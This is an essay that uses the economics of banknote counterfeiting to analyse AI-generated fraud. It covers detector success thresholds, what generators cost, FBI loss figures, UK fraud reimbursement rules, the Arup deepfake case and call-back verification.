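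Open models also make watermarks in closed models' text less reliable. Someone can have a closed model write an essay and an open model reword it, and the result may have no detectable watermark. The open model can be much less capable than the closed one, since it only has to rephrase the essay.

From 2027, California's amended law also bars websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks. That could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't affect the copies people already have. Old US banknotes pose a similar problem, but unlike downloaded models, they gradually wear out.

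## Why counterfeiting stays rare and whether the same forces limit AI fakes

Many people barely look at the banknotes they accept, yet the public and banks in Britain, the euro area, Canada and Australia find at most a few dozen fakes a year for every million genuine notes. Quercioli and Smith's model explains this through incentives. People check notes only as carefully as the risk of losing money justifies, and counterfeiters continue only while enough of their notes are accepted to cover their costs. The same reasoning applies to anyone who makes fakes for money, so it helps show how good a detector of AI fakes has to be.

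### What receivers and counterfeiters weigh up

A person who accepts a banknote loses money on it only if the note is fake, the person misses this, and whoever handles it next does not. Quercioli and Smith assume that nobody knowingly passes on a fake, which is a crime. The average cost of accepting a note is then:

receiver's cost = e + κ × (1 − V) × δ × Δ

Here e is the effort of checking, expressed in money, and κ is the share of notes that are fake. V is the receiver's chance of catching a fake, δ is the chance that the next person or bank catches it, and Δ is the note's face value. V rises with effort and falls with the quality of the fakes, q. Only their ratio matters, so if counterfeiters double the quality, people have to double their effort to catch the same share.

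Suppose one note in 10,000 is fake, and each person who handles a fake has a 50% chance of catching it. The expected loss on a $100 note is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $100, or a quarter of a cent. A cashier on $18 an hour earns that in half a second, so a better check that took any longer would cost more in wages than it could save. For a $5 note, the expected loss is one-twentieth as much.

The counterfeiter chooses how good to make the fakes, and earns:

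profit = f × x × Δ − c(q) − L

Here x is the number of notes made, f is the share that gets into circulation, c(q) is the cost of producing fakes of quality q, and L is the expected punishment. Careful checking lowers f directly and also helps the police seize more notes. If counterfeiting is profitable, more criminals take it up, and if it loses money, some give up. Profit therefore settles at zero:

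f × x × Δ = c(q) + L

### Why people check valuable notes harder

If people checked $100 notes no more carefully than $20 notes, a fake $100 note would earn five times as much for little extra cost. More criminals would make them, and people who accepted $100 notes would see more fakes and lose more on each one they missed, so they would check harder until the extra profit was gone. Counterfeiters also put more work into valuable notes, but in the model checking effort rises faster than quality, so a smaller share of the fakes gets through.

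US data fit this prediction. Dividing the fakes that got into circulation by all those passed or seized gives the share that got through. Multiplying that share by the face value gives the average cost of a fake, including expected punishment, at which a counterfeiter would break even:

| Note | Share of fakes that got through | Break-even cost per fake |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 67% | $3.37 |
| $10 | 60% | $5.95 |
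| $20 | 47% | $9.30 |
| $50 | 38% | $19.20 |
| $100 | 36% | $35.70 |

The right-hand column also shows the most that criminals should pay each other for fakes. An official at the Bank of Canada told Quercioli and Smith that the predicted prices were realistic. If every fake cost the same to make, a fake $100 note would need to get through only a twentieth as often as a fake $5 note. The share that actually gets through falls by only about half, because counterfeiters spend more on fakes of higher-value notes.

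Better evidence that people check valuable notes more carefully comes from the Federal Reserve, which receives worn and surplus notes from commercial banks. It finds a larger share of the fake $1 and $5 notes than of the fake $20 and $50 notes, even though the low-value fakes are generally the worst made and most should be caught before they reach it. Apparently people hardly look at small notes, so even bad fakes keep circulating. But the Federal Reserve's share rises again for $100 notes, perhaps because commercial banks miss more of the best fakes.

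### Why few fakes circulate

Imperfect checks can make counterfeiting unprofitable, since a counterfeiter whose costs are high needs a large share of the notes to get through. The model also gives the number of fakes at which the market settles. People will make the effort that keeps profits at zero only if there are enough fakes around to make it worthwhile:

κ = marginal cost of checking ÷ (δ × Δ)

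The marginal cost of checking a note is 100 times the cost of raising the chance of catching a fake by one percentage point. Quercioli and Smith estimate that it peaks at about a quarter of a cent, for the $100 note. If the next person or bank catches half of all fakes, that gives $0.0025 ÷ (0.5 × $100), or 50 fakes per million notes. If there were more fakes than that, people would look harder and counterfeiters would lose money. A glance costs so little that even very few fakes make it worthwhile.

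The quarter-cent estimate comes from the counterfeiting figures, however, so it can't independently confirm the explanation. An independent test would require measuring how long people spend checking notes and how many more counterfeits they catch when they look longer.

In the model, heavier punishment reduces the number of fakes and also leads people to check less carefully, because they have less to fear. That may be why counterfeits can stay scarce in Australia even though most people there rarely or never check their notes. Making notes easier to check also reduces counterfeiting, since people catch more fakes with less effort. Notes worth less than the expected punishment aren't worth faking even if nobody checks them. Without punishment, this lower limit on the value of notes worth faking disappears.

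Other economists have reached different conclusions. *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011) describes a model by Nosal and Wallace in which counterfeiting is a threat but never happens, which is hard to reconcile with Canada's experience in 2004. In Fung and Shao's own model, counterfeiting does happen, but making checks more expensive tends to reduce it, because sellers who face costly checks stay out of the market unless enough buyers carry genuine money. Quercioli and Smith found the opposite, so the effect of cheaper checks depends on how sellers behave. Fung and Shao also assume that every fake disappears after one use, so nobody in their model fears being stuck with a bad note. Quercioli and Smith's model is closer to how cash changes hands, and they tested it on millions of real counterfeits.

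### The success rate a faker needs

Suppose a gang makes 10,000 fake $20 notes, and production and expected punishment together cost it $100,000, or $10 a note. The notes have a face value of $200,000, so the gang breaks even if half of them pass. If 60% pass, it makes $20,000, and other gangs have a reason to start counterfeiting too. If only 40% pass, it loses $20,000. A detector that missed 40% of fakes would seem poor in most tests of AI detectors, but it would make this counterfeiting unprofitable.

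Now suppose a fake message costs $1 to make and send, can win $1,000, and carries no risk of punishment. The sender breaks even if one message in a thousand succeeds. In general:

break-even success rate = (cost of an attempt + expected punishment per attempt) ÷ gain from a success

If 2% of the messages would succeed without a detector, each $1 message brings in $20 on average. To remove the profit, a detector has to stop 95% of them. The share rises as messages get cheaper:

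| Cost per message | Break-even success rate | Share a detector must stop |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| $1 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| $0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| $0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% |

If a fraudulent message costs $1 to send, a detector that stops 95% of them raises the average cost of each one that gets through to $20. A detector that stops only half would have the same effect if each message cost $10 to send. Defenders can therefore make up for a mediocre detector by making fraud more expensive or riskier.

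People who receive many fakes also become more suspicious, which lowers the fakes' success rate without any detector. But $1 messages stay profitable until people ignore or see through 999 in every 1,000, and people have little reason to be that suspicious unless fakes are common. People that suspicious would also ignore many honest messages.

### What a fake costs and how many people can make

For their DF26 test videos, Shykula and colleagues made 1,626 five-second clips with three freely available generators. They recorded about 440 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, an average of 16 minutes a clip. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, a clip would cost about 80 cents. The slowest generator, Wan 2.2, took 33 minutes a clip, and the fastest, LTX 2.3, took three minutes, or about 15 cents.

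A better fake banknote costs more to make, which limits how good most counterfeits are. Better AI videos don't have to cost more. Of the clips from these three generators, volunteers found those from LTX, the cheapest, hardest to recognise as AI-generated. Developers pay for better quality once, when they train the generator, and everyone who downloads it benefits.

Making the clip is only a small part of the work of a fraud, though. Criminals also have to find victims, keep up conversations with them, and control bank accounts that can receive the money. AI has made the conversations easier too. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), investment scammers use it to quickly generate thousands of unique conversations.

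Quercioli and Smith assume a counterfeiter can make only a limited number of notes, because every attempt to pass one risks discovery and large numbers of fakes attract the Secret Service. A scammer who sends a million messages takes no comparable risk with each one. Fake notes also leave circulation once detected, while people can keep copying a fake video after fact-checkers expose it.

Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, in just over a million complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million:

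| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $30 million |
| Technical and customer support scams | $19 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million |
| Fake job applicants and other employment fraud | $13 million |

The total is about 11 times what the American public lost to counterfeit money in 2011, but only about 4% of all reported internet crime losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, cost victims $3 billion, according to the FBI. Complaints that mentioned AI made up only 1% of those losses.

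These figures may be far too low, because many victims don't know that the scammer used AI. They may also include some complaints that mention AI for other reasons, such as a fake investment in an AI company. Either way, criminals steal billions of dollars without using AI, so even a perfect detector of AI content would miss much of the fraud.

### The chance of punishment

Quercioli and Smith assume that the authorities eventually catch every counterfeiter. That assumption is probably too strong for a teenager who prints a few $20 notes, but counterfeiting is still risky. The Secret Service estimates that close to 99% of counterfeiting arrests end in a conviction.

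Fraudsters face much less risk. The BBC's *Fraud victims 'are being failed' by justice system* reports fewer than 13,000 prosecutions in England and Wales in a year when a national survey estimated 4.1 million frauds, or roughly one prosecution for every 315 frauds. If the sender of the $1 message faces those odds after each success and regards a prosecution as a $50,000 loss, the expected punishment is $159 per success. That reduces the average gain from $1,000 to $841, so the break-even rate rises only from one success in 1,000 messages to one in 841.

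The comparison with all frauds is a little unfair to the police, since they can't pursue cases they never hear about. Victims report only about one fraud in seven, according to an estimate in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, which would mean about one prosecution for every 45 reported frauds, or 2%. For other crimes with a victim, police had charged or summonsed a suspect in 7.3% of the cases recorded in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*. In 2022 the National Audit Office found an even lower rate for fraud, with fewer than one in 200 reported cases leading to a charge, according to Credit Connect's *Just one in two hundred fraud cases lead to charges* (2022).

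One prosecution can stop a criminal who has defrauded hundreds of people, so the number of cases understates what the police achieve. In December 2025, Indian investigators working with the FBI arrested six people over a call-centre network that had defrauded more than 600 Americans, with reported losses of $48.7 million. But the two countries' joint operations led to only about 175 arrests in 2025, against more than 80,000 complaints to the FBI about this kind of fraud. Callers can work entirely from abroad, while a counterfeiter has to put notes into circulation in the country that uses them or find someone there who will.

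### Who bears the loss

A shopkeeper who accepts a fake note loses its full value, which is why shopkeepers check notes. When others expose a fake video, the person who shared it and the platform that showed it usually lose nothing. Fraud victims do lose money, but most encounter a particular scam only once and have no chance to learn from it.

The UK has tried moving the loss to companies that handle payments all day. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, criminals trick people into sending money themselves. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 each. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that no other country requires this.

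Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. The value fell most at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the rule caused at least part of the decline.

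There are good reasons to be cautious about the evaluation's findings. The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the evaluation of its own rule. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. When Frontier collected the data, some victims had not yet realised they had lost money. Some criminals may also have switched to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Counterfeiters similarly switch denominations when a central bank improves only one.

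The banks' own figures seem to show the opposite. Seers reports that APP fraud losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Those losses are recorded when banks close cases, while Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen. Investment scams can take a long time to come to light, so many of the cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rule.

A guarantee of repayment could also make customers careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected fraud levels, and only 24% of surveyed consumers knew about the rule. Firms can refuse to repay customers who take too little care, but they rejected only 3% of claims on that ground in the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

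### Controlling materials and redesigning the genuine article

Central banks and their suppliers restrict access to security paper, special inks and intaglio presses. Nobody can restrict access in this way to the three generators that Shykula and colleagues downloaded. Companies that run generators on their own computers can refuse requests, but the four commercial systems in the DF26 study rejected only six of about 800. Those requests described unnamed people in casual videos and interviews. The researchers didn't ask the commercial systems for official statements, because that might have broken the platform's terms. A criminal would ignore those terms, but might get more refusals when asking for a named politician.

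Bank accounts are a better target for control, because most frauds need one to receive the money and a generator can't produce one, however cheap video becomes. The account often belongs to a "mule", who moves stolen funds for someone else. The British rule gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for mules, because that bank now pays half of the victim's loss. Criminals can ask for cryptocurrency instead, and complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded.

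A central bank can also redesign a note when counterfeiters learn to copy it, but nobody can redesign a finance director's face or voice, or the way people write. A news agency can add a provenance signature to its photographs, but most genuine recordings will have none for years. A company can, however, change within a day what an employee has to do before sending money.

### Calling back on a known number

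In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom turned out to be impostors or fakes. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the criminals had found video and audio of the people they impersonated on YouTube and used deepfakes to imitate their voices. Arup confirmed that the voices and images were fake and that nobody had broken into its internal systems, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

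The employee was suspicious at first, but the familiar faces and voices reassured them, according to Dezeen. On the fake finance chief's instructions, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reports that the transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, and that the fraud was discovered only when the employee checked with the company. Police had made no arrests when they announced the case in February.

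Even if each attempt had cost $100,000 to prepare, the criminals would have broken even by succeeding once in 256 attempts.

A deepfake detector might have flagged the call, but the employee could probably also have exposed the fraud without examining the video, by ringing the real finance chief on a number from the company directory before the first transfer. The other people on the call looked like independent confirmation, but all of them reached the employee through a link that the criminals controlled. A call to a known number doesn't go through that link. To defeat it, the criminals would have to control the phone line or the person who answers, and a more realistic face doesn't help with either.

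Employees who check a payment request by phone have to get the number from somewhere other than the suspicious message. Even then, criminals can sometimes take over the real number by getting the phone company to move it to a new SIM card, which the FBI tracks as "SIM swap" fraud. Employees may also skip the call when a supposed boss tells them the payment is urgent or secret, so a company has to make the call compulsory and accept that it will delay some genuine payments.

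The arithmetic resembles the receiver's choice in the banknote model. Suppose a call costs $10 in staff time and always exposes a fraud:

| Payment | A call pays for itself if more than this share of payments is fraudulent |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 10 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Calling back is worthwhile for large payments even when fraud is very rare, but companies need a cheaper check for small ones. British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This takes the customer almost no effort and works the same way whether the payment request came in a clumsy email or a flawless video. It can't protect a customer who ignores a mismatch warning or knowingly pays an account in a stranger's name.

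Families can also use call-backs. In what the FBI calls distress scams, criminals sometimes clone a relative's voice and ask for emergency money. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams involving AI in 2025. A grandparent who hangs up and calls the relative's usual number doesn't have to judge whether the voice was real.

### What corresponds to a central bank

The Bank of Canada responded to counterfeiting in the early 2000s with measures that included issuing new notes and encouraging shops to check the notes they received, according to Fung and Shao. It could lead this response because it was the only issuer of the notes and had a direct interest in people trusting them.

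No single body issues all genuine video or writing the way a central bank issues banknotes. Camera makers can add signatures, AI companies can add watermarks and platforms can remove fakes, but each controls only part of the problem, and none can withdraw the billions of unsigned photographs already online. The closest counterpart to a central bank is a payments regulator, which can set rules for every firm and collect fraud figures from all of them. Banks see the transfers that criminals need, much as sorting machines check the notes that shops have accepted.

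However, most of the banks' power begins when a customer tries to pay, and the deception often starts earlier, on social media. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) asks the regulator Ofcom to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. UK Finance represents the firms that now have to reimburse victims, so it has an interest in sharing the cost. Its argument still fits the banknote model, because platforms that lost money on fraud would have more reason to look for it. Evidence from the reimbursement rule suggests that this can work.

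### Where defenders of payments have the advantage

A counterfeiter who spends a fake note walks away with goods or real change, usually without giving a name. A bank transfer leaves a record, and banks can sometimes stop the money before criminals withdraw it. In March 2025, an older house buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to criminals who had posed as a title company by email. The FBI and the banks froze the account, which had also received money from other victims.

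In 2025 the FBI started this procedure in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted thefts, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The success rate for fraud in general would be much lower, because someone reported these cases in time and the FBI chose to pursue them. The frozen money equaled only about 3% of the year's reported losses from internet crime.

Investigators can also find victims who haven't noticed anything wrong. The FBI's Operation Level Up warned 3,780 people in 2025 that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them hadn't known. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. Someone who has believed a scammer for months may never think to run a video through a detector, so an outside warning can work where the victim's own checks have failed.

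Defenders can also act faster than central banks. A bank can change its rules on suspicious transfers for all its customers overnight, while a new banknote takes years to design, and the old ones stay in circulation.

These advantages depend on the criminal needing a payment. A false video of a politician or a sexual deepfake does its harm when people see it, and there is no transfer for a bank to freeze. A newsroom can call someone at the scene before it publishes, and it has reason to because a mistake would damage its reputation. Most viewers can't do that, and they have little reason to try because believing or sharing a fake usually has no consequences for them.
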